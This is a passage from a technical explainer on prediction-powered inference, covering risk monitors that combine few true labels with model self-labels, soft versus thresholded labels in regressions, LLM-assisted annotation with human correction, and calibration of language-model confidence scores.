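Suppose the lender also has 60 loans that have not ended, with an average surrogate loss of 0.08. The estimated risk is 0.08 + 0.125 = 0.205. The four true labels alone would have given 0.185. The PPI estimate is 0.02 higher because the model is less confident about the 60 loans than about the four.

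Only loan 2 has a nonzero difference, because a hard self-label matches the true label whenever the model is right. When the model is wrong, the difference is the model's largest probability minus the probability it gave the true class, which for loan 2 is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The correction grows with the number of mistakes and with the model's confidence in them.

This also lets the monitor detect concept shift. In the worsening-economy example, where loan 1 ends up late and loan 3 defaults, the surrogate losses don't change, but the average difference rises from 0.125 to 0.52, which brings the estimate to about 0.60.

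The estimate is unbiased however bad the surrogates are. The proof takes three steps:

1. The unlabelled examples come from the deployment data, so their average surrogate loss has the expectation E[ũ].
2. The labelled examples come from the same data, so the average difference has the expectation E[u] − E[ũ].
3. The sum is E[u], which is the risk.

For example, a broken labeller might produce a surrogate loss of 1 for every loan. The estimate would be 1 + (0.185 − 1) = 0.185, the same as the estimate from the true labels alone.

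*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the PPI formula for an average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. Angelopoulos and colleagues had already noted the connection. They present their contribution as simple algorithms that work with any prediction model and for many quantities besides averages.

### How much variance the surrogates remove

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use, and bad surrogates add noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the surrogates an adjustable weight, which Zhang and colleagues call η:

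estimate = average u (labelled) + η × [average ũ (unlabelled) − average ũ (labelled)].

Setting η = 1 gives the original formula, and setting η = 0 removes the surrogates from it. The two averages in the square brackets have the same expectation, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed η.

To find the best weight, let σ² be the variance of the true loss, σ̃² the variance of the surrogate loss and ρ the correlation between them. The labelled and unlabelled examples are independent, so the variance of the estimate is

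(1/n) [σ² − 2ηρσσ̃ + η²σ̃² (1 + n/N)].

Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives

η* = ρσ / [σ̃ (1 + n/N)],

and putting this back into the variance gives

**(σ²/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)].**

The factor σ²/n is the variance with true labels alone, and the bracket is the share that remains after adding the surrogates. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues use one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples per time step, so the bracket is 1 − 0.9375ρ²:

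| Correlation ρ | Share of variance left | True labels per step with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 16 |

In the last row the surrogates are as good as true labels, so one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones are worth 16 labels. But the benefit depends on the square of the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 the 15 unlabelled examples add only a third of a label. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb for planning studies, that a model which explains half of the variation in the outcome roughly halves the number of labels needed.

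The weight matters most when the surrogates are poor. If the true and surrogate losses have the same variance and a correlation of 0.3, then compared with using true labels alone, a weight of 1 makes the variance 47% larger, while the best weight, 0.28, makes it 8% smaller.

### Estimating the weight from few labels

The correlation isn't known in advance, so the weight also has to be estimated from labelled data. With few labels, the error in that estimate can add more variance than the surrogates remove. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote in *PPI++* that their intervals always improve on those from labelled data alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this is only true in the limit of many labels.

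Mani and colleagues calculate the exact variance for a version that splits the labels in half and uses each half to set the weight for the other. If the surrogates are unrelated to the truth, the variance is 1 + 2/(n − 2) times what it would be with the n labels alone, which is an 11% increase with 20 labels. When the true and surrogate values follow a normal distribution and m labels determine the weight, the surrogates help only if their correlation with the true values is above 1/√(m − 2).

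Using the same labels to set the weight and compute the estimate generally biases the estimate. The usual variance formula then always gives a smaller number than it would for labels alone, even when the true error is larger. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein structure data where the surrogates had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. With 20 labels, the confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the wider intervals from labels alone.

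The monitor of Zhang and colleagues avoids most of this. It calculates each step's weight from the previous 60 steps, so the weight doesn't depend on the current labels. With one label per step, the weight is based on 60 labels, and by the rule for normal data the correlation would need to be only about 0.13. Brier losses are far from normal, so 0.13 is only a rough guide. The 60-step window is a compromise, since shorter windows did better when the shift was abrupt and longer ones did better when it was gradual.

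A single weight also applies equally to every surrogate. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) argues that models predict well for some kinds of input and badly for others, and that adding predictions can make an estimate worse if the bad ones outweigh the good ones. It recommends using predictions selectively. For instance, a lender might use self-labels only for the types of loan where the model's confidence has been informative.

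### From the estimate to an alarm

Zhang and colleagues put the corrected estimate into the labelled monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas. They keep the alarm rule but compute the lower bound on the running risk from the average of the corrected estimates over all steps so far. The upper bound on the source risk also uses surrogates, with a fixed weight of 1.

The anytime-valid bound only works for values between 0 and 1, and a corrected estimate can fall outside that range. Suppose the one labelled image has a true loss of 0 and a surrogate loss of 1, while the unlabelled images all have surrogate losses of 0. With a weight of 1 the estimate is −1. In general it lies between −η and 1 + η, so the monitor rescales it:

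rescaled estimate = (estimate + η_max) / (1 + 2η_max),

where η_max is the largest weight allowed.

The guarantee is the same as for the labelled monitor. With the settings in the experiments, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 25%. This holds for any kind of shift and any labeller, including the deployed model itself. It requires that each weight depend only on earlier data and that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. A 25% limit is high, and an owner who wanted 5% would have to wait longer for every alarm.

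The rescaling makes it harder to detect that the risk is above the alarm limit. With η_max = 1, it divides the gap between the two by three. The noise shrinks by the same factor, but the bound's margin also depends on the width of the range, which doesn't shrink. Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the delay when the model is already over the limit at the first step. They simulate an error rate of 50% with a limit of 42%.

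If the surrogate error rate is also 50% and each monitor uses the best setting of its bound, the formula gives about 152 steps with one true label per step and no surrogates. Adding 15 surrogates changes this as follows:

| Correlation ρ | Share of variance left | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogates | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 156 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 126 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 94 |

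At a correlation of 0.5, the surrogates remove 23% of the variance but only 4% of the delay. Without the rescaling, the delay would have been 122 steps. At a correlation of 0.3, the surrogates make the monitor slightly slower. The penalty matters less when the risk is just over the limit, because the alarm then takes longer and noise accounts for more of the delay.

### When the model supplies its own labels

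In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the deployed model, a fairly small image classifier called ResNet-32, label CIFAR-10 photographs that gradually became noisier. They used these hard self-labels as surrogates and the Brier score as the loss. The corrected monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 790 for the monitor that used only the true labels.

Self-labels therefore saved about 30 steps. The monitor received one true label per step, so they saved about 30 true labels out of 790, or 4%. This small saving took almost no extra computation, because the model had already calculated its probabilities.

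The choice of loss was essential because, under 0–1 loss, hard self-labels make every surrogate loss 0. Both averages in the square brackets of the weighted formula are then 0, so the estimate depends only on the true labels, whatever the weight. The formula for the best weight also fails, since it would divide by a variance of zero. The monitor could even be slower than one that uses only true labels, because the rescaling would still widen the range.

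Under the Brier loss, the surrogate loss is smaller when the model is more confident. With two classes and a confidence of s, it is (1 − s)², which is 0.01 at s = 0.9 and 0.16 at s = 0.6. If less confident predictions are wrong more often, the surrogate loss is correlated with the true loss, and the correction can use that correlation.

But the correlation can't be very high, even for a perfectly calibrated model, because confidence gives only the chance of a mistake. Among predictions with a confidence of 0.9, the surrogate loss is always 0.01, while the true loss is 0.01 for nine in ten of them and 0.81 for the rest. If a calibrated two-class model has confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the correlation is 0.33, and using one label and 15 self-labels per step then removes about 10% of the variance. The correlation in the CIFAR-10 test may have been higher, but one would still expect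 the gain to be small.

Soft self-labels might do a little better. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best surrogate is proportional to the expected true value given the input. If the model is fully calibrated, the expected loss under soft self-labels equals the expected true loss among inputs with the same probabilities, so no other function of the probabilities can correlate better with the true loss. In the example with evenly spread confidences, soft self-labels would raise the correlation from 0.33 to 0.38 and remove 13% of the variance.

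Zhang and colleagues also tried self-labels in a simulated radio link. A base station with 16 antennas estimates the properties of the radio channel once, then must detect when they have changed enough to need a new estimate. The phone sends pilot symbols, whose values are agreed in advance, mixed in with the data. Each block has one pilot symbol for monitoring, which provides a true label, and 32 data symbols, for which the decoder's own output serves as the label. Under the squared loss, the corrected monitor again raised its alarm earlier on average than one that used only the pilots. Channel monitoring is perhaps the most natural use of the method, because the transmitter can supply true labels in every round using a known share of the transmission.

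### Miscalibration delays the alarm

A label-free monitor can miss a violation or raise a false alarm when the model's confidence no longer matches its error rate. Here the true labels correct the average error in the surrogates, so miscalibration can only make the estimate noisier.

Suppose a two-class model makes half of its predictions with a confidence of 0.95 and half with 0.6. The table compares a calibrated version with an overconfident one, again with one label and 15 self-labels per step:

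| | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Share right at confidence 0.95 | 95% | 85% |
| Share right at confidence 0.6 | 60% | 50% |
| Brier score from hard self-labels alone | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| True expected Brier score | 0.144 | 0.199 |
| Average of the corrected estimate | 0.144 | 0.199 |
| Correlation ρ | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Variance removed | 26% | 6% |

The self-labels alone give the same score for both versions, so they don't reveal the overconfidence. The corrected estimate is right on average in both cases. But the overconfident version's self-labels remove hardly any variance, so the alarm for that version comes about as late as it would with true labels alone, or slightly later because of the rescaling.

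Not all miscalibration does this damage. If every surrogate loss were half of the true loss, the correlation would be 1, and a larger weight would make up for the difference. What reduces the benefit is a weaker link between confidence and mistakes, so a model that ranks its answers well is useful here even if its probabilities are too high. (A larger weight does widen the range, which increases the rescaling penalty.)

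A shift could also make the model wrong more often when it is confident. The best weight would then be negative, but Zhang and colleagues allow only weights of zero or more, so the monitor would in effect use only the true labels.

Their tests with poor labellers are consistent with this. On the noisy photographs, a monitor that adapted its weight to an inaccurate labeller did about as well as one that used only true labels, while one with the weight fixed at 1 sometimes did worse.

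### Labels from a second model

Most of the experiments used a separate model as the labeller. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, Zhang and colleagues used a much deeper network trained on the same dataset, this time with 0–1 loss. The true risk crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 800 with true labels alone and at about step 760 with the labeller, so the labeller cut the delay by about a fifth. The advantage remained in another test where the noise rose and fell.

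They then monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from five benchmarks on subjects including medicine and common sense. From step 200 on, they mixed in harder questions, chosen because a larger model from the same family got them wrong. The true risk crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with true labels alone, and at about step 500 with surrogate labels from the larger Qwen2-VL-7B.

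Better labellers did better:

| Labeller | Average alarm, weight fixed at 1 | Average alarm, adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

GPT-4.1 cut the delay after the crossing by almost a third, from about 250 steps to 170. The weakest labeller shortened it by about 20 steps with an adaptive weight and by almost nothing with a fixed one. The way the harder questions were chosen may have disadvantaged the Qwen labellers, since models from one family probably make some of the same mistakes.

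The best results therefore came from a labeller far stronger than the model it was checking. An owner may well have a stronger model that is too slow or expensive to deploy, but the strongest models have no such labeller. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the labeller is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited surrogate labels. The proof assumes that both scores are binary, marking each answer right or wrong, and a somewhat weaker version covers continuous surrogates.

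For example, suppose a model and a labeller are each right 90% of the time on a task with two classes. The surrogate loss is 1 whenever they disagree. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree 20% of the time, and the model is wrong in only half of those cases. The squared correlation between true and surrogate loss is then 0.44, so the surrogates can replace at most 44% of the true labels. If they share half of their mistakes, this limit falls to 20%. If the model is its own labeller, they share all of their mistakes and the surrogates replace no true labels, which matches the earlier result for hard self-labels under 0–1 loss.

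Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice. On two language-model benchmarks, the saving rarely exceeded half, and did so only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. So if the labeller is no better than the model, an owner would do at least as well by paying for a second true label at every step, which also halves the variance and needs no rescaling.

The correction is necessary even when the labeller is accurate. Dorner and colleagues show that if surrogate and true scores agree 85% of the time, the average surrogate score can be up to 15 percentage points too high or too low, which is three times the tolerance in the lender example.

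### Which true labels the monitor needs

The guarantee depends on a few true labels that represent the current deployment data. In the main experiments, one randomly chosen label arrived at every step without delay, which many real monitors can't rely on.

Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of all loans but only 10% of labeled loans, and each mistake raises the true loss 0.5 above the surrogate. The correction should be 0.10 but comes out as 0.05, so the estimate stays 0.05 too low however many labels arrive. Lenders face this problem with rejected applicants.

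If engineers choose which cases to label and know each case's chance of selection, they can give more weight to the labels of cases that were unlikely to be selected. Mani and colleagues note that PPI is a special case of a causal inference estimator that weights labels this way. But weighting can't correct for applicants who have no chance of getting a label.

When labels arrive late, as they did for the diagnostic tool that Kopanitsa followed, a monitor could wait and apply each label to the week it belongs to. The estimate would then be unbiased, but it would measure the risk from weeks ago. Combining old labels with this week's surrogates would be worse, because the shift may have changed how wrong the surrogates are.

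The true labels also have to be ones the labeller was not trained on. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train the prediction model and to correct it makes the model's errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. An engineer who retrains a labeller on the monitor's true labels therefore needs new true labels for the correction.

Zhang and colleagues tested a partial remedy for when true labels arrive only at every k-th step. The monitor uses the corrected estimate at those steps and Schirmer and colleagues' label-free bound in between. This combination was still faster than the monitor with true labels alone. But the label-free bound brings back the assumption about false positives that the true labels were meant to replace, and the result depends more on that assumption when labels arrive less often.

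*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) uses predictions on unlabelled data to strengthen a betting test like the one behind anytime-valid bounds. In simulations and language-model evaluations, the test detected differences more often than PPI, even when the predictions were inaccurate and unlabelled data were limited. Its guarantee against false alarms holds under label shift or concept shift, whereas the monitor of Zhang and colleagues needs no assumption about the kind of shift.

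## Confident predictions used as data in statistical studies

Researchers also use surrogate labels as data about the world. An economist may want to know how much more interest self-employed borrowers pay than employees with the same credit record, but the lender never recorded who is self-employed. A classifier can predict whether each borrower is self-employed, and the economist can then use the predictions in a regression or a count.

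*When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) describes the usual practice, which comes from methods for training classifiers. The researcher picks a cutoff, typically 0.9 or 0.95, and treats the predictions above it as true labels. The researcher then counts the remaining cases as non-members of the group or, if the classifier is unsure about them, drops them from the study.

### How a cutoff shrinks an effect

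Suppose self-employed borrowers pay 8% interest and employees with the same credit record pay 6%. A calibrated classifier gives each of 1,000 such borrowers one of three probabilities of being self-employed:

| Probability | Borrowers | Share self-employed | Average interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 95% | 7.9% |
| 0.60 | 400 | 60% | 7.2% |
| 0.05 | 400 | 5% | 6.1% |

The researcher sees the probabilities and the interest rates but not who is self-employed. The estimates depend on what the researcher does with the probabilities:

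| Method | Share self-employed | Interest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 45% | 2.00 |
| Above 0.9 self-employed, everyone else employed | 20% | 1.25 |
| Above 0.5 self-employed, everyone else employed | 60% | 1.33 |
| Only predictions with confidence above 0.9 | 33% | 1.80 |
| Probabilities used directly | 45% | 2.00 |

With a cutoff of 0.9, 95% of the borrowers labelled self-employed really are. But the 800 borrowers labelled as employees include 260 who are self-employed, and their higher interest rates raise that group's average to 6.65%. The gap between the two groups shrinks to 7.9 − 6.65 = 1.25 points. Dropping the 400 uncertain borrowers makes the estimated gap more accurate, but it leaves a smaller sample, and the estimated share of self-employed borrowers is still wrong.

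Kurbucz derives the factor by which a hard label multiplies the true effect:

κ = E[a_hard × a_soft] / E[a_hard²].

Here a_soft is a person's probability minus the average probability among people with the same control variables, and a_hard is the same difference for the hard label. With the 0.9 cutoff, κ is 0.10/0.16 = 0.625, so 2 points becomes 1.25 points. A researcher can calculate κ without any true labels, but the value is correct only if the classifier is calibrated.

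Hard labels can also make a wrong estimate look precise. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) extends the analysis to several classes. In its main simulation, using the most likely class as the label gave a confidence interval that was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value 1% of the time. The paper also cites a study of North Carolina voter records in which a commercial file undercounted African-American voters by 28.2 points. The study attributed 11.9 of those points to giving each voter the most likely label.

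### Using the probabilities instead

Let G be 1 for a self-employed borrower and 0 for an employee, let Y be the interest rate, and let X be the controls, such as the credit record. Kurbucz's regression model is

E[Y | G, X] = μ(X) + τG,

where μ can be any function and τ is the gap we want to know. We don't observe G, but we have a probability p. If p is calibrated given the controls, so that P(G = 1 | p, X) = p, then averaging over G gives

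E[Y | p, X] = μ(X) + τp.

A regression of the interest rate on the probability and the controls therefore recovers τ. In the table, the interest rate rises by 1.1 points between probabilities of 0.05 and 0.60 and by 0.7 points between 0.60 and 0.95, which is 2 points per unit of probability in both cases.

The derivation also needs an assumption that a companion paper, *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (Kurbucz, 2026), states explicitly: once we know G and X, p must tell us nothing more about the expected outcome. That paper writes the soft estimate as

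τ = E[(p − r(X)) (Y − m(X))] / V*, with V* = E[(p − r(X))²],

where r(X) and m(X) are the average probability and the average outcome among people with the same controls. V* measures how much the probability still varies among those people.

Ordinary calibration isn't enough for this method. Suppose half of the borrowers live in a city and half in the country, and the classifier gives only the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. In the city, 80% of borrowers get the higher one, and in the country 20% do. The shares who are self-employed are:

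| | Probability 0.8 | Probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| City | 85% | 40% |
| Country | 60% | 15% |
| Both together | 80% | 20% |

The bottom row would pass any standard calibration check. But within both the city and the country, the shares differ by only 45 percentage points where the probabilities differ by 60. A regression that controls for location would therefore give an estimate only 75% as large as the true effect.

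Researchers can test for this on a labelled subset by checking whether the controls still help to predict G given p. They can then recalibrate the probabilities. Without labels, they have to argue that the condition holds.

The companion paper argues that a correct probability automatically satisfies the condition if it is based on richer information than the controls. Its example is the method US regulators use to estimate a borrower's race from surname and location. But the method doesn't use the credit record, so the credit record could still predict race among borrowers with the same probability. The neighbourhood could also affect the loan directly, which would violate the other assumption.

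### How far a calibration error can shift the estimate

Suppose the true probability is p + η, where the error η can vary from person to person but is never larger than δ in either direction. The companion paper shows that the bias is then τE[aη]/V*, with a = p − r(X), so

|bias| ≤ |τ| × δ × E|a| / V*.

If half of the borrowers have a probability of 0.9 and half 0.1, with the same controls, then |a| is 0.4 and V* is 0.16. An error of up to 0.1 can shift the estimate by at most 25% of the true effect. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, |a| is 0.1 and V* is 0.01, so the same error can shift it by 100%. For example, the true probability could be 0.5 for everyone, and the regression would then find no effect.

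*When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* gives a different bound, |τ| δ E|2p − 1| / (2V*). The companion paper explains that this bound applies to an estimator that subtracts the average outcome people would have if the classifier were calibrated, an average a researcher wouldn't know. That is probably why the simulated biases were so far below the bound. With a true effect of 1 and δ = 0.1, the supposed worst case shifted the estimate by 0.38, while the bound was 0.94.

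### When the probability adds nothing to the controls

The soft method fails completely if the classifier uses only the control variables. If the classifier predicts self-employment from age and region, and the regression controls for both, everyone of the same age and region has the same predicted probability, so V* is 0 and the formula for τ becomes 0/0. The regression can't separate an effect of self-employment from an effect of age and region, however much data there is.

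An estimate of V* may not reveal the problem. When Kurbucz gave a classifier only the controls, the estimated V* was between 0.0016 and 0.0065, although the true value was 0. Adding random noise to the probabilities raised the estimate above 0.02 but didn't help, because the noise contained no information about the group.

The remedy is to give the classifier information that the regression doesn't control for. Suitable information is hard to find because it has to predict group membership without predicting the outcome in any other way. For example, occupation predicts self-employment well, but a lender may also set interest rates by occupation.

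### Simulations and a test on census data

Kurbucz simulated 3,000 unlabelled cases with a true effect of 1 and a V* of about 0.02. The soft estimates averaged between 0.98 and 1.01. Hard labels gave estimates of 0.25 with a cutoff of 0.5 and 0.15 with a cutoff of 0.9, close to the predicted κ of 0.25 and 0.17.

Keeping only confident cases had mixed results. The soft method's mean squared error was 0.048 in this test:

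| Confidence cutoff | Cases kept | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2,538 | 0.454 |
| 0.75 | 913 | 0.076 |
| 0.90 | 180 | 4.72 |
| 0.95 | 57 | 21.9 |

At 0.90, the estimates were off by about 1.7 on average, while Kurbucz's formula for this version predicted 0.3. Kurbucz attributes the difference to the small and unstable selection of cases. But the average over 400 runs has a standard error of only about 0.07, so the formula itself seems to miss something.

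The soft method also had to compete with simply using the labelled data. In another simulation, a regression on 500 true labels beat the soft method on 2,000 unlabelled cases at every level of V*. The soft method's mean squared error was 1.7 times as large when V* was 0.055 and 394 times as large when it was 0.002. (The text of the paper counts the first of these as a win for the soft method, but its own table shows a loss.)

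The real-data test used UCI Adult, a set of 30,162 census records. The hidden group was people earning over $50,000, the outcome was years of education, and the controls were age, sex and working hours. The classifier also used occupation, marital status and other details. In the full data, high earners had 2.02 more years of education after controlling for those three variables. The mean squared errors over 30 random splits were:

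| True labels | Labelled data alone | Soft method | Hard labels, cutoff 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 1.47 | 0.05 |

The soft method did worst, and adding labels made it worse. With 2,000 labels, its estimate was 1.19 years too high. Kurbucz attributes this to the difficulty of estimating r(X) and m(X). Another likely cause is that occupation predicts education even among people with the same income, which violates the assumption that the probability adds no information about the outcome.

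Kurbucz also concludes that the cutoff did little harm, because hard labels kept about 92% of the effect. That figure compares the hard estimate with the true value. If the soft estimate was inflated, the hard one probably was too, and dividing the hard estimate by the soft one gives a κ of only 0.58. The hard estimate may have come close to the true value because the inflation partly offset the loss from the cutoff.

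The paper recommends using the labelled data if their standard error is smaller than the soft method's, and otherwise using soft labels when κ is far from 1. Kurbucz says this rule would select the labelled data on UCI Adult, but most of the soft method's error there was bias, which a standard error doesn't include. The companion paper describes a version of the rule that compares estimated mean squared errors instead.

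Kurbucz acknowledges that the simulations use simple tabular data, that the real-data test uses only one type of classifier, and that the method assumes exact calibration. The results also don't show how well thresholding works for training classifiers.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A researcher who uses a confidence cutoff can have people label the uncertain cases instead of discarding them or guessing their labels. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant way to combine people and language models in annotation. If people label only the uncertain cases, though, the model's confident mistakes stay in the data.

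Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, avoid this by giving every text some chance of a human label:

1. A language model labels every text. A second prompt asks for the probability that the label is right.
2. As human labels arrive, another model learns to predict the squared error of the language model's label from that confidence.
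3. Each text gets a human label with a probability π proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error, scaled to fit the budget.

To estimate an average, they then calculate

(1/n) Σ [λĤ + (H − λĤ) ξ/π],

where Ĥ is the model's label, H is the human label, and ξ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not. This is prediction-powered inference with each human label weighted by 1/π, which keeps the estimate unbiased in large samples even if the confidence is wrong. The weight λ works like η in the monitor of Zhang and colleagues.

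Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts yes or no. It is wrong on 4% of the 800 it is confident about and on 36% of the other 200. The square roots of these error rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so an uncertain text should be three times as likely to get a human label. With a budget of 100 labels, about 57 go to the confident texts and 43 to the uncertain ones. With λ = 1, this makes the variance of the correction 27% smaller than choosing texts uniformly at random would. If people labeled only the uncertain texts, they would miss the model's 32 mistakes on the confident ones.

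Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on headlines about global warming, news articles with a political leaning, and requests that people had rated for politeness. The table shows results with 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means the estimate was as precise as one from 650 human labels alone. The last column shows how often a nominal 90% interval based only on the model's labels contained the true value.

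| Quantity estimated | Gain, guided by confidence | Gain, random choice | Coverage, model's labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and stance on warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

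The method needed about 250 to 750 human labels to match the precision of 1,000. The model's own labels were often misleading. They agreed with people more in the global-warming task than in the other two, yet the link estimated from them had the wrong direction.

It isn't clear how much of the saving came from the confidence scores. The method that chose labels at random always used λ = 1, while the guided method used the best λ. Using the best λ for both would have been a fairer comparison. When Gligorić and colleagues added noise to the confidence scores in the global-warming task, the gain fell only from 43% to 41%, even though the scores no longer differed significantly between right and wrong labels. They present this as evidence of robustness, but it also suggests that the scores contributed little in that task.

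If a model is overconfident, using its confidence to choose which texts humans label can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose a text with a stated confidence of 0.99 has a 1% chance of being labelled. If it is labelled and the model was wrong, that mistake counts a hundred times. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) found that setting the chances directly from GPT-4o's stated confidence often gave very wide confidence intervals on text-annotation tasks. The paper's remedy makes the chances more equal when the confidence scores predict errors poorly. In the paper's tests, this was almost never worse than either random or confidence-guided choice, although it needs some early human labels to judge the scores.

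*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results from testing 2,361 hypotheses on 37 annotation tasks from published social science. Uncorrected labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about statistical significance for roughly 31% of the hypotheses. Gligorić and colleagues' method, confidence-driven inference, and a similar correction brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was already about 10%.

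More recent methods change how researchers choose texts for human labelling or when they stop labelling. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) directs human labelling to the demographic groups whose answers the model predicts worst. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets researchers check the confidence interval after every label and stop once it is narrow enough.

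## Language models that score their own answers

Gligorić and colleagues got their confidence scores by asking GPT-4o how likely its labels were to be right. Unlike a classifier, a language model outputs text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its built-in probabilities only apply to the next token. Engineers commonly use four methods to get a confidence score for a whole answer.

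### Four scores and the events behind them

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra.

| Score | How to obtain it | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Multiply the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer | The model writes exactly this text after this prompt |
| P(True) | Ask the model whether "Canberra" is right and read off the probability of the word "True" | The model writes "True" after this question |
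| Stated percentage | Ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 | The answer is right |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and count how often "Canberra" comes back | The model gives this answer again |

Only the stated percentage refers to correctness, but the model generates it as text, so it need not match how often the answers are correct. The other three are probabilities of what the model will write. Any of the four may still be calibrated, but checking this requires true labels.

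Another problem with token probability is that different wordings of a correct answer, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", split the probability between them. Multiplying the token probabilities also gives long answers low scores, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6, which is not the probability of any event.

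The score also depends on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only that text, using five open models and four question-answering datasets. The answers' token scores averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a best guess and its probability. The score after the bare question was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 model-dataset pairs, and the score after the original prompt was above it in all 20.

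The AUROC of the token score rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of the stated probability stayed at 0.702. Which score looks better depends on where a researcher reads the token probabilities. Anyone who uses a confidence cutoff would therefore need to set it under the same prompt that the deployed system uses.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, so it doesn't expose a mistake the model makes consistently. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say "Sydney" every time.

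Five matching answers from one model are weaker evidence than five matching answers from independent sources, because a model's answers to the same prompt often contain the same mistake. If each answer were right 70% of the time and the mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong only 0.24% of the time. If the answers always shared their mistakes, all five would be wrong 30% of the time. Real models fall somewhere in between.

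Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, measured how well disagreement among a model's answers to the same prompt predicts errors. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, collected five answers per prompt from each model, and took the most common one as the model's answer. Disagreement predicted wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.80, depending on the model. By type of task, the AUROC was 0.656 for multiple-choice questions, 0.680 for school maths problems and 0.963 for instructions such as writing a sentence without digits.

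The last figure overstates how well the signal works without labels. For those instructions, Arana and colleagues compared the five attempts by whether each text had obeyed the instruction, which is the correctness label itself. The other two figures are better than chance, but the signal still misses many confident mistakes on those tasks. These two figures also measure only ranking, not calibration.

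### Measured calibration

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated percentages of 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model can't know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The score is the top-label Brier score. Each question has four options, so someone who guesses at random and states 25% every time scores 0.1875.

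Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both scoring 0.103. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting, 0.121 at the high setting and 0.141 at the low one. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, scoring 0.367. Its stated confidence was nearly always either about 25% or more than 80%, and it was badly overconfident about puzzles and book quotations. All three developers have since released newer models.

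ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a lower score as better calibration, but the score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. Had it stated 82.7% for every question, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so its actual confidence scores improved on a constant by 0.040. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 with an accuracy of only 70.5%. A constant 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence was worth 0.103. The model and the volunteer have nearly the same Brier score, but the volunteer's confidence contributed far more to it. (One volunteer is not much of a human baseline, of course.)

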